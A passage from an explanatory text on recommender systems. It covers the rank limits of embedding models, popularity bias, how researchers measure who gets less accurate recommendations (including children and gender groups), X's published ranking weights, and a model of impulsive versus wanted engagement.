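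The platform may even welcome such a protest if it measures success by total engagement, because every insincere like would count as a gain. Networks of bots could use the same method to promote items that nobody wants.

### Interests that one vector cannot combine

A user can also have interests that are each common but rarely occur together. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, call a set of $K$ items *jointly accessible* if some user vector exists for which those items are the top $K$ recommendations. If a set isn't jointly accessible, no user can get it as their top $K$ recommendations, whatever they do.

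Suppose people who like football tend to dislike accordions, people who like cookery tend to dislike gardening, and training has therefore placed four videos at opposite points:

| Video | Embedding | Score for a user at $(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Football | (1, 0) | $a$ |
| Accordion | (−1, 0) | $-a$ |
| Cookery | (0, 1) | $b$ |
| Gardening | (0, −1) | $-b$ |

Each of these videos can come first for some user. But Ruth, who likes football and accordions equally, can't get both as her top two. If $a$ is positive, accordion scores below zero and ranks below cookery or gardening, at least one of which scores zero or more. If $a$ is negative, football ranks below one of them for the same reason. If $a$ is zero, cookery or gardening comes first unless all four tie.

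Representing Ruth by several vectors solves this. The platform scores each video against each vector and keeps the highest score. With one vector at (1, 0) and another at (−1, 0), football and accordion both score 1 and the other two videos score 0. Guo and colleagues prove that if every item can come first for somebody, $K$ vectors per user are enough to make every set of $K$ items accessible.

They then simulated a population in which 20% of users belonged to a minority. Each minority user had one interest that only the minority shared and one that was common in the majority. With one vector per user, over 99% of the items shown to minority users came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% under ideal recommendations. The top two recommendations never included both topics, although 30% of the ideal pairs would have.

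This outcome looks like the opposite of the low-rank result, where minority users received only popular items. Which one occurs depends on whether the minority's taste is strong enough to get a dimension in the model. Without that dimension, the model treats minority users as if they were mainstream. When the dimension exists, the minority's items sit far from everything else, and a user vector close enough for them to be recommended is too far from the other items that person likes.

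Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern using ten million real film ratings from MovieLens. Among the 400 most popular films, only 8.1% of the possible pairs appeared together as anyone's top two. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar ones. The right figures are unknown because the data don't show each person's full tastes.

Longer vectors make more combinations possible in principle. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed length there are collections in which some sets of documents can never be the top results, and shows such failures in leading text-search models. It also notes that nobody can predict which kinds of combination will fail. Training can also be an obstacle. In the simulations by Guo and colleagues, with vectors of 64 numbers, there was usually a user vector that would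 produce a given pair, but ordinary training rarely found it. Increasing the length to 128 numbers made predictions more accurate but did not make recommendations more varied.

### Popular items and people who avoid them

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than it should. Researchers disagree about what the right amount is. One common benchmark is the share of popular items in the user's own history. If 30% of the films in a user's history were hits, about 30% of the films recommended to them should be hits.

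Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, applied this benchmark to a million MovieLens ratings. They compared three groups of users: the fifth with the smallest share of popular films in their histories, the fifth with the largest, and everyone in between. All four personalised algorithms they tested recommended each group a larger share of popular films than it had watched. The increase was largest for users with niche tastes.

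Part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured the shift, as a percentage of the average popularity of each group's past films. Suppose everyone is recommended the same films, each rated by 30% of users. That is a 20% rise in popularity for someone whose past films average 25%, but a 200% rise for someone whose past films average 10%. The figures therefore show that the algorithms didn't adjust enough to niche tastes, but they don't show that the algorithms recommended hits more heavily to niche users than to others.

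These niche users had rated more films than the other groups, probably because people who watch a lot eventually run out of popular films. If shrinkage were the only factor, they would get good recommendations. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) likewise finds more highly active niche users than expected in three datasets. Data from these users are especially useful for improving recommendations, including those for mainstream users, which is one argument for giving such niche users more weight in training.

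Algorithms predict unusual tastes less well even when everyone supplies the same amount of data. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, tested five algorithms on three datasets. In one, 2,513 people had all rated the same photographs of faces, and in another, 14,116 people had all rated the same 100 jokes. The third was MovieLens, where people rate different numbers of films. They measured how often an algorithm put two items in the same order as the user did. The average was between 60% and 71%, but for the worst-served 1% of users it was between 41% and 46%, below the 50% expected from chance.

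Differences in accuracy between users were too predictable to be explained by luck alone, though bad luck will put some people in the bottom 1% of any test. Analytis and Hager calculated how closely each person's ratings matched other people's on average, and how much that match varied across those other people. On faces and jokes, these two numbers accounted for 64% to 86% of the variation in accuracy between users. On MovieLens they accounted for 12% to 54%, depending on the algorithm.

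More recent evidence suggests that recommenders do not always favour hits. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Music, tested a transformer on four public datasets. On three of them, the average user's recommendations were slightly less popular than the items in the user's history, and on the fourth they were about as popular. The recommendations also included too many items of middling popularity and too few of both the biggest hits and the most obscure items.

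This is consistent with the earlier finding about niche users, since an average over all users can hide a group that gets too many popular items. List length may also matter, because Schirmer and colleagues scored lists of 100 items, while the 2019 study used lists of ten, and a longer list has to go beyond the most popular items. Their result counts against suppressing popular items for everybody. When they pushed all users' recommendations towards obscure items, the mismatch with people's histories more than doubled on two of the four datasets.

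### How far large sequence models escape

The theorems about rank and joint accessibility apply to models that compare one vector per user with each item's vector, as many transformers do at the last step. A transformer's vector for Ruth can change between her football mornings and her accordion evenings. But if the vector has 64 numbers, the table of scores still has a rank of at most 64, even with a row for every possible history. At any one moment, the model may be unable to recommend some combinations of items together.

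*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025), which studies models that fill in missing facts, reviews evidence that low rank does little harm when a model needs one best answer, but much more when it has to give correct probabilities to all plausible answers. A feed is closer to the second case, since it needs many good items in a sensible order. One remedy is to average several sets of probabilities, each from its own vector, which resembles giving a user several vectors.

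Some systems avoid the final dot product. LinkedIn's ranking model processes each candidate post together with the member's history, so no single vector has to suit every post. The theorems don't apply to that step, but they can still apply to retrieval, where platforms often use dot products because they are fast to compute. The ranking model can't rank a post that retrieval didn't return.

Popularity also enters the scores for a reason that has nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, analyses models that predict a user's next item by turning dot products into probabilities. When such a model predicts perfectly, the score of item $i$ for a history $c$ is

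$$\text{score}(c,i)=\log\frac{P(i\mid c)}{P(i)}+\log P(i)+a_c$$

The first term measures how much more likely the item is after this history than in general. The second is the item's overall popularity, which is the same for every user. The third doesn't affect the order of the items. The formula holds for any network that ends in a dot product, including a transformer.

Suppose the football row accounts for 2% of all plays and the bellows video for 0.002%. Ruth's history makes her 100 times as likely as usual to play the bellows video and half as likely to play the football row. Her chance of playing the bellows video next is then 0.2%, and her chance of playing the football row is 1%. If the model's job is to predict her next play, it should rank the football row first, even though her history suggests a strong interest in the accordion. It isn't clear that this should be called a bias.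 But "popularity" here means the share of logged actions, so it includes any advantage the platform gave football by showing it more.

Cheng also trained a model on Alibaba shopping logs, with the popularity term separated from the dot product. This removed 98.6% of the shared popularity component from the dot-product scores. The model's predictions became slightly worse, and accuracy traded off against the range of items it recommended.

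*Generative recommenders* are the strongest test of whether scale helps. They use a language model to write out a short code for the next item, piece by piece. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, tested three of them on Amazon shopping data. The most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. The researchers don't compare this with those items' share of purchases, so it is unclear how much the recommenders over-represent them.

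They conclude that larger models don't solve the problem on their own, but their figures show a partial improvement. Enlarging one recommender from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its hit rate on the less popular 80% of items from 0.21% to 0.92%. (A hit means the user's next item was among the ten recommended.) The average popularity of its recommendations fell by a third. Its hit rate on all items remained much higher, rising from 9.8% to 11.7%.

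Yin and colleagues blame the training method. The code pieces that belong to rare items appear mostly as wrong answers, so training keeps lowering their probability. The error then compounds as the model writes an item's code piece by piece. If the model overrates the popular option by a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps, it overrates the popular item by a factor of about 3.4 overall.

Cheng studied the same kind of training update and reached a different conclusion. With enough data, the increases and decreases in an item's score cancel out once the model predicts the right probability, so being the wrong answer in most examples does no lasting harm. Cheng instead attributes the problem to small samples and incomplete training. The count of an item expected to appear four times in the data will typically be off by about 50% through chance alone, compared with 1% for an item expected 10,000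 times. If this is right, larger models can loosen the limit on rank but can't make up for a shortage of data.

### Whether feedback loops make users more alike

If each model favours common tastes and the next one trains on people's reactions to it, this *feedback loop* could gradually make users more alike. Researchers often simulate the loop because platforms rarely let outsiders observe it for long, and experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results.

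Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase records of about 2,200 Amazon customers to simulate shoppers who sometimes picked from a recommended list and sometimes chose for themselves. The recommender retrained regularly on their purchases. Following recommendations made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Nearly all of the added variety came from medium and heavy buyers, and light buyers hardly changed. Whether shoppers grew more alike depended on the algorithm.

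The same team, with Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, extended the work to music in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). They compared eight algorithms over two simulated years and varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. They measured the similarity between two people as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen.

On the Amazon data, shoppers grew more alike. Under three of the algorithms, the average similarity between shoppers more than doubled when they always followed recommendations instead of never following them. One of the three concentrated demand so heavily that coffee purchases rose 36% when shoppers followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, while some other products lost most of their purchases.

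In the Last.fm data, listeners barely converged. The largest increase in similarity was about 15%, and similarity fell slightly under one algorithm, which recommends items similar to those a person already chose. Averaged over the algorithms, listeners became very slightly less similar during the two years. The most popular music gained plays mainly because its existing listeners played it more.

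Differences between the catalogues may explain much of the contrast. The Amazon simulation had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items. The items were broad product types, so two people who bought different brands of coffee counted as having made the same choice. The Last.fm simulation had 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, which gave people many more ways to remain different.

Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual variety fell steadily on both datasets under every algorithm, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But the decline was about as steep no matter how often people followed recommendations. It may come more from the rules for choosing without a recommender, under which 40% of the options came from a person's own most frequent past choices and another 40% from the most popular items overall. The simulations left out anyone active in fewer than three months of a year, so they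 provide little evidence about the lightest users.

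## How researchers measure who is served worse

Every age group, gender and country includes people with unusual tastes, so an algorithm that fails those people may not fail any one group as a whole. To find out whether it does, most researchers run offline tests, in which they train an algorithm on part of a public dataset and check how well it predicts the rest. Audits of live feeds study what a platform showed people. Because offline tests measure accuracy, "served worse" here usually means "predicted less accurately". Someone can be predicted badly and still be glad of her feed, as the example of Ruth's road-closure notices showed.

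### Scoring predictions against a hidden history

Researchers hide part of each user's history, often a fifth, and train the model on the rest. The model then ranks items that are not in the visible history, and any hidden item in the resulting list counts as a hit.

Hits near the top of the list should count for more, because people pay more attention there. The most common score, *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), gives a hit at position $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$. It adds up the credits and divides by the highest total the list could have earned:

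$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum with every hit at the top}}$$

Here $k$ is the length of the list, and $r_i$ is 1 if the item at position $i$ is a hit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the researchers hide two videos that Ruth watched, one on bellows and one on tuning reeds, and the model recommends three:

| Position | Video | Hidden item? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
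| 1 | Football row | No | 0 |
| 2 | Bellows repair | Yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Reed tuning | Yes | 0.50 |

The credits add up to 1.13. With the two accordion videos in the top positions, they would add up to 1.63, so Ruth's NDCG is 1.13 / 1.63 = 0.69. Moving the football row to the bottom would raise it to 1.

Researchers average these scores within each group and test whether the difference between the averages is larger than chance would produce. Only scores from the same dataset are comparable. A good algorithm may score 0.3 when it chooses among 3,000 films and 0.03 when it chooses among 100,000 songs, because finding the hidden songs is much harder.

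### Gaps by gender, age and country

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of recommendation accuracy between demographic groups and found differences in both of their datasets. The larger group did not always get the more accurate recommendations, so a group's share of the data can't fully explain the differences.

Neophytou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different algorithm on the Last.fm and MovieLens data. Recommendations were more accurate for men than for women in both datasets, and accuracy declined with users' age. The researchers also compared countries, which the 2018 study had not done, and found that Last.fm listeners from countries with many users in the data got more accurate recommendations than listeners from countries with few. Accuracy showed no such trend with GDP, which suggests that listeners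 benefit from having many compatriots in the data rather than from living in a rich country.

The size of these gaps is hard to judge because the paper mostly reports whether they were statistically significant. With thousands of test users, a difference too small for anyone to notice can be significant. The gender gap was significant by NDCG but not by *mean reciprocal rank*, which depends only on how high the first hit appears. One possible reason is that the researchers scored lists of 1,000 recommendations. NDCG gives a hit in the last position a tenth of the credit it gives a hit in the first, so some of the gap may come from hits further down the list than anyone would scroll.

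Neophytou and colleagues then trained a second model to predict each user's NDCG from their age, gender, country, usage and taste for popular items. As a check, they included the last digit of the user's ID, which should have no effect. Usage was the best predictor in both datasets, followed by taste for popular items. On Last.fm, the p-value (the probability of differences at least that big arising by chance) was about 0.0007 for gender, but for usage it had 155 zeros after the decimal point. Some ID digits ranked above some of the age groups, so a few of the apparent age effects were probably noise.

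MovieLens users who liked popular films got more accurate recommendations, but on Last.fm the listeners with the most distinctive tastes also got accurate recommendations. Neophytou and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm could recommend artists those listeners had already played. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their design, because the data have one entry for each pair of listener and artist, so an artist hidden for the test can't also be in the visible part of that listener's history.

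Women and older people used Last.fm less, which could explain part of the gaps in accuracy. Whether that makes the gaps less worrying depends on why these groups used it less.

### Genre mix and stereotyping

A list can contain no hidden items and still suit the user, for instance if it offers Ruth good accordion videos that she has never seen. *Calibration* is a more forgiving measure, which compares the mix of genres in a person's recommendations with the mix in their history. Write $p(c)$ for the share of genre $c$ in the history and $q(c)$ for its share in the recommendations. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, use a standard formula for the mismatch:

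$$\text{miscalibration}=\sum_c p(c)\,\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

If 70% of the videos Ruth watched were about repairs and 30% were about football, and her recommendations are 40% repairs and 60% football, her miscalibration is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18. The score would be zero if the two mixes matched exactly. The formula fails if the recommendations omit a genre the user has watched, because it then divides by zero. Some researchers avoid this by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two.

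Ahn and Lin also measure *stereotyping*, by which they mean that recommendations differ less from person to person than people's tastes do. For a single user, the score is

$$\text{stereotyping}=D(p,\bar p)-D(q,\bar q)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average user's history, $\bar q$ is the average user's recommendations, and $D$ is a distance between two mixes. Suppose the average user watches 20% repairs and 80% football, and gets recommendations in the same proportions. Ruth's history is 0.56 from the average and her recommendations are only 0.10 from it, so her score is 0.46. The algorithm has moved her most of the way towards everyone else, as shrinkage would.

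Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on 5,180 MovieLens users. Averaged over the algorithms, recommendations were less well calibrated for women than for men, and for older users than for younger ones. All five algorithms stereotyped older users more than younger ones, but they differed in which gender they stereotyped more. The simplest algorithm, which recommends what similar users liked, had the lowest accuracy and the most stereotyping but the best calibration.

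They also report that users with unusual tastes are stereotyped more, but their definitions partly guarantee this. They define unusual taste as $D(p,\bar p)$, which is also the first term of the stereotyping score, so the score would rise with unusual taste even if the recommendations had nothing to do with the user.

### Children in music, film and books

Children are a useful test case because they supply little of the data and their tastes differ from adults'. An algorithm that simply followed the majority should serve them badly.

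In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) studied the 2013 listening records of 18,065 Last.fm users. They counted 12- to 16-year-olds as children and 17- to 29-year-olds, who did most of the listening, as the mainstream. They trained the algorithms on data from June to August and tested them on data from October, which is more realistic than hiding random items because the model can't learn from later listening. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, using a different set of Last.fm records, from 2009, as well as MovieLens film ratings and Book-Crossing book ratings. For films and books, the mainstream group was aged 18 to 49.

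Both studies included the matrix-factorisation method of Hu, Koren and Volinsky, with these results:

| Data | Measure | Children | Mainstream | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, 2013 | NDCG | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| | Miscalibration | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Music, 2009 | NDCG | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| | Miscalibration | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Film | NDCG | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 |
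| | Miscalibration | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Books | NDCG | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| | Miscalibration | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

In the 2013 music data, children's NDCG was 45% higher than mainstream listeners', and their recommendations were better calibrated. In the film data, children's NDCG was 9% lower than the mainstream group's, and their recommendations were less well calibrated. In the book data, children's accuracy appeared higher than the mainstream group's, but the difference wasn't significant with so few children, and their genre mix was clearly the worst matched.

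The most likely explanation for the contrast is that children prefer hits in music but not in film or books. In the 2009 music data, the average song in a child's history was 23% more popular than in a mainstream listener's. The average film in a child's history was 7% less popular than in an adult's. Children had also rated fewer films, an average of 123 compared with 174 for adults. Both differences put children at a disadvantage in film, because popularity and usage were the best predictors of accuracy in the earlier Last.fm and MovieLens study.

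The researchers also retrained the algorithms on children's records alone, which should have improved children's recommendations if adults' data were distorting them. In the 2013 music data, the accuracy of matrix factorisation didn't change and its calibration improved a little. In the replication, accuracy fell in all three domains, including by two thirds in books, from 0.106 to 0.034. Children seem to benefit from having their data pooled with adults', but leaving out the adults also removes most of the data. Training on an equally small sample of users of all ages would separate the effect of removing adults from the effect of having less data.

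Ungruh and colleagues also scored a recommender that picks items at random, which is a good check on the method. It cannot favour anyone, so any gap it produces must come from chance or from the test itself. In the book data, random recommendations scored 0.005 for children and 0.002 for mainstream users, a statistically significant difference. This gap is tiny compared with the scores in the table, but it is a reason to distrust small gaps that pass a significance test.

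### Equal averages and unequal users

Men and women can have the same average NDCG even if many people in both groups get nothing useful. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared inequality between groups with inequality between individuals when language models made the recommendations. One of its measures was the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For the most accurate MovieLens recommender in the study, the index was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.71 between individuals.

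Much of the second number is due to chance, because each person's test provides so little information. Only 38% of the users had a hidden film among their ten recommendations, and the other 62% scored zero. If every user had the same 38% chance of a hit, and every hit earned the same score, the Gini index between individuals would still be about 0.62. Averaging over a group removes much of this luck, so even a recommender that treated everybody alike would probably produce a large difference between the two figures.

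When groups are small, the worst-off can score zero by chance. For job recommendations, Rampisela and colleagues divided applicants by degree, field of study and years of experience, which produced 36 groups with a median size of seven. About 5% of applicants got a hit. The worst-off groups scored zero under every model, which is unsurprising because a group of seven would get no hits about 70% of the time if every applicant had a 5% chance. Combining several characteristics is a sensible way to find people whom broad averages hide, but it needs far more test users than these datasets contain.

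The choice of inequality measure can reverse the ranking of the models. In the job data, the least accurate recommender ranked as the fairest of the eight versions tested by standard deviation between individuals, but as the least fair by Gini index. Almost everyone scored zero, so their scores were nearly equal in absolute terms, but a handful of applicants had all the hits. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2026) argues that researchers often adopt such measures without checking which recommendations would produce the best or worst score, or whether the formula sometimes divides by zero.

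### What the datasets leave out

Demographic comparisons require demographic labels, and many users don't supply them. A fifth of the Last.fm users in the Neophytou study gave no age. Of these, 21% were in the lowest of the seven usage bands, compared with 8% of 19- and 20-year-olds, so excluding people without labels removes light users disproportionately. The 2013 music study started with about 120,000 people and kept 46,000 after excluding those without a valid age between 12 and 65. The remaining labels are self-reported, and nobody verifies them.

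None of these datasets is a sample of a wider population. The MovieLens users joined a film-rating website in 2000. The Last.fm users chose to have a website record what they played, so they were probably keener on music than most people. A gap in either dataset is evidence about how an algorithm can treat a group, but not about how large the gap is on Netflix or Spotify today.

Preparing the data can remove the people a study is about. The Book-Crossing data began with 35,029 users, about 2,500 of them children. The researchers filtered it repeatedly until every remaining user and book had at least five ratings. This left 6,950 users, 266 of them children. About one child in ten remained, compared with one older user in five, and children's share of the data fell from 7.2% to 3.8%. The book results therefore describe unusually keen young readers. *Stairway to Fairness* left out everyone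 under 18 to avoid processing minors' data, and its job-recommendation test used 523 people from an original 321,000.

Exposure bias affects the hidden items too. If an older system rarely showed women the films they would have liked best, and a better model recommends those films, the test will count most of those recommendations as misses. The test could make the gender gap look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whose histories the older system narrowed more.

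The choice of significance test can change whether a study finds a difference between groups. Ungruh and colleagues first found no significant difference between the genres that children and mainstream adults watched in a set of MovieLens ratings. When they replicated the analysis on the same ratings, using tests that make fewer assumptions about the data, they found significant differences in 15 of the 18 genres.

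Interviews can bring out concerns that logs don't record. For *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), Porcaro and Monaldi interviewed 21 Italian listeners in 2023, for about 17 minutes each, asking a single open question about whether algorithms reflect musical realities. They analysed which emotionally loaded words tended to occur together in the answers, a method that is based on psychoanalytic theory and relies a good deal on the interpreter's judgement. The listeners often contrasted Italian music with a global English-language standard, but said much less about gender.

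The study did not measure recommendations, and it cautions against generalising from so few people. But it suggests that complaints are a poor guide to some kinds of unequal treatment. An Italian listener can hear that a playlist is mostly in English, but a woman sees only her own recommendations and can't tell whether men get better ones. There is some evidence that women's recommendations differ. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) found that most of the music recommenders they tested intensified popularity bias for female users. None of the accuracy studies described here compares listeners by language, the difference the Italian listeners noticed.

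### Whether to adjust for usage

Because usage predicts accuracy so well, an analyst might *control* for it by comparing only men and women who use a service equally. This makes sense if usage is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects accuracy and differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to the recommender. But if people use the service less because its recommendations are poor, controlling for usage can hide the harm.

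Suppose an app has 100 men and 100 women. Heavy users have an average NDCG of 0.40 and light users have an average of 0.20, regardless of gender.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Average NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Women | 40 | 60 | 0.28 |

The women's average is 0.04 lower, and controlling for usage reduces the gap to zero. It may be that more of the women are busy and would use any such app lightly. In that case the algorithm treats equal records equally, and women get worse recommendations because it has less data on them. Another possibility is that 60 of the women were heavy users last year but got worse recommendations than the men, so 20 of them cut back. The table is the same in both cases, but in the second, controlling for usage removes the effect of the problem the analyst was looking for.

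People who leave distort the figures further. If 30 of the 60 women who use the app lightly delete it, the average for the remaining women rises from 0.28 to 0.31. The gap nearly closes because the women with the worst recommendations are no longer in the data.

Something like this may have happened on Last.fm, where the people who used it least got more accurate recommendations than those who used it slightly more. Neophytou and colleagues compare this with a finding by Rishabh Mehrotra and others that people dissatisfied with a search engine may keep using it only for easy queries, which then succeed. A listener who has given up on Last.fm's suggestions might likewise open it only to play something very mainstream. Another explanation Neophytou and colleagues offer is that new users name some favourite artists when they sign up, so their early listening is easy to predict.

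Both the raw and the adjusted comparisons are worth reporting because they answer different questions. An engineer deciding what to fix needs the adjusted comparison, which shows whether people with equal records get equally good recommendations. Someone asking whether women get a worse service needs the raw gap, since a woman with poor recommendations is no better off because a man with an equally short history gets them too. Both comparisons are also worth reporting when a study controls for a taste for popular items, which would probably explain much of the difference between children and adults in film recommendations.

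To establish why a group uses a service less, researchers need records over time that show whether bad recommendations come before a drop in use. An experiment would be better still. The platform would improve recommendations for a random set of light users and measure whether they come back. The MovieLens and Book-Crossing data can't support either method, and outsiders can't run the experiment themselves. LinkedIn's results with its new ranking model suggest that better recommendations can increase use. But time spent rose more among daily users than among monthly ones, so an improvement of that kind would widen the gap in usage and the gap in the data available to train the next model.

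## What the ranking score counts as wanting

Even with perfect predictions of Ruth's actions, someone would still have to decide how much each action counts towards a post's score. The invented app gave comments a heavy weight, so it ranked the football argument above the bellows video. X, formerly Twitter, publishes its weights, so outsiders can see which reactions it treats as signs that a person wants a post.

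### The weights X published

On 13 August 2026, X released the working configuration of its "For You" feed, including the weights. Its stated aim, according to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, is to let people audit the ranking code and criticise it. For each post and viewer, X's ranking model makes about sixty predictions, mostly probabilities that the viewer will take some action. The score is their weighted sum:

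$$\text{score}=0.5\,P(\text{like})+5\,P(\text{reply})+20\,P(\text{copied link})+\dots-234\,P(\text{report})$$

Antipov (2026) lists most of the weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, adds the weight for viewing time.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
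| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises a separate Business Insider analysis that gives the same weights for likes, reposts, replies, follows and copied links.

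These numbers change often. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula. It kept the weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so frequently, as Narayanan explained in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the current version across releases. By early December 2026, X had moved the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps and raised the weight on a like to 0.708. The weights on blocking, muting and reporting were the same as in August. Mick reads the releases with the help of an AI model, so there may be errors, but the starting figures match Antipov's.

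### Why rare actions get large weights

X's ranking formula uses predictions about one viewer, not counts of the likes or reports a post has received. X says that viewers are on average over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

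Suppose the average chance of a like is 5% and the average chance of a report is 0.005%. The like term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to an average post's score, and the report term subtracts 234 × 0.00005, or about 0.012. If X gave reports a weight of −0.5, equal in size to the weight for likes, the report term would subtract only 0.000025, which would hardly ever change the order of two posts.

For the same viewer, X does weigh the probability of a report 468 times as heavily as the probability of a like. If Ruth is 0.1 percentage points more likely to report one post than another, she has to be 46.8 points more likely to like the first to make up the difference. But a weight reflects both how rare an action is and how much X cares about it, so the table can't show whether X thinks a copied link is forty times better evidence of interest than a like. The link's higher weight may simply reflect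 that people copy links much less often.

### A post to enjoy and a post to argue with

Suppose X is choosing between two posts to show Ruth. One is a photo of a restored accordion, and the other claims that bus drivers are overpaid. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are X's from August.

| | Weight | Accordion: probability | Accordion: points | Bus drivers: probability | Bus drivers: points |
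|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.060 | | 0.088 |

Ruth is ten times as likely to like the accordion photo. The post about bus drivers still ranks first because she has a 3% chance of writing a furious reply, which counts as much as a friendly one. Her small chances of dismissing or reporting the post subtract less than half of what the predicted reply adds.

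With the December weights, and assuming that a reply still counts for 5, the accordion photo scores 0.081 and the bus post 0.078. The order reverses although Ruth's predicted behaviour is the same. But if Ruth follows both posters and they follow her back, X adds 15 to the reply weight, and the bus post leads again by 0.53 to 0.11. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes this bonus as a bet on conversation. The predicted replies include quarrels as well as chats, and the proportion of each may differ between political groups.

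X has started to deal with one version of this problem. It labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its own description, doesn't count predicted replies towards those posts' ranking. Mick could not confirm that X had switched on the ranking change. X might also fail to label the post about bus drivers, whose author never asked anyone to reply.

Viewing time is a weaker sign of wanting than a reply, because people can stare at something without choosing to. Narayanan warned in 2023 that ranking by such reactions would promote trashy posts that people can't help looking at. Social Media Today reported that Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, has made the same point about the "car crash we can't look away from". X gives viewing time a weight of 0.004 a second. If the model predicts plain seconds, ten of them add 0.04, nearly as much as a 10% chance of a like did in August. The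 weight may also grow. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk announced in October that X was building models to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. X has not explained how much these predictions will count.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models why people often react to things they would rather not see. It starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, which the host then refills. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been kind, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the crisps away.

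In the model, each person has a deliberate side, called system 2, and an impulsive side, called system 1. Ruth decides deliberately whether to open the app. After each item, there is some chance that impulse carries her to the next one before she has thought about it. If it doesn't, she decides deliberately whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to Ruth while she still wants to be there.
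- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- $q$, the *span*, is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
- $p$, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item carries her on to the next one by impulse.

Ruth begins by watching items she wants. There are $1/(1-q)$ of these on average, and she gains $\bar v-W$ from each. Once she has had enough, impulse keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which give her nothing and cost her $W$ each. Adding these up gives

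$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{value}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose an item she wants is worth 3, her time is worth 1, and the span is 0.8.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (24 if she came) | 0 (−9 if she came) |

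As the platform picks more moreish items, Ruth's sessions get longer but she gains less from them. If the platform records only session length, this looks like an improvement. Her sessions reach their maximum of 15 items when the moreishness is 10/11, and at that point she gains nothing from them. If the items get any more moreish, she is better off without the app, so she quits, and the engineers see steady growth end without warning.

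The length of a session can't show whether the user wanted every item or watched some on impulse. A session of nine items is worth 6 to Ruth if she watched four of them on impulse, but 18 if she wanted all nine.

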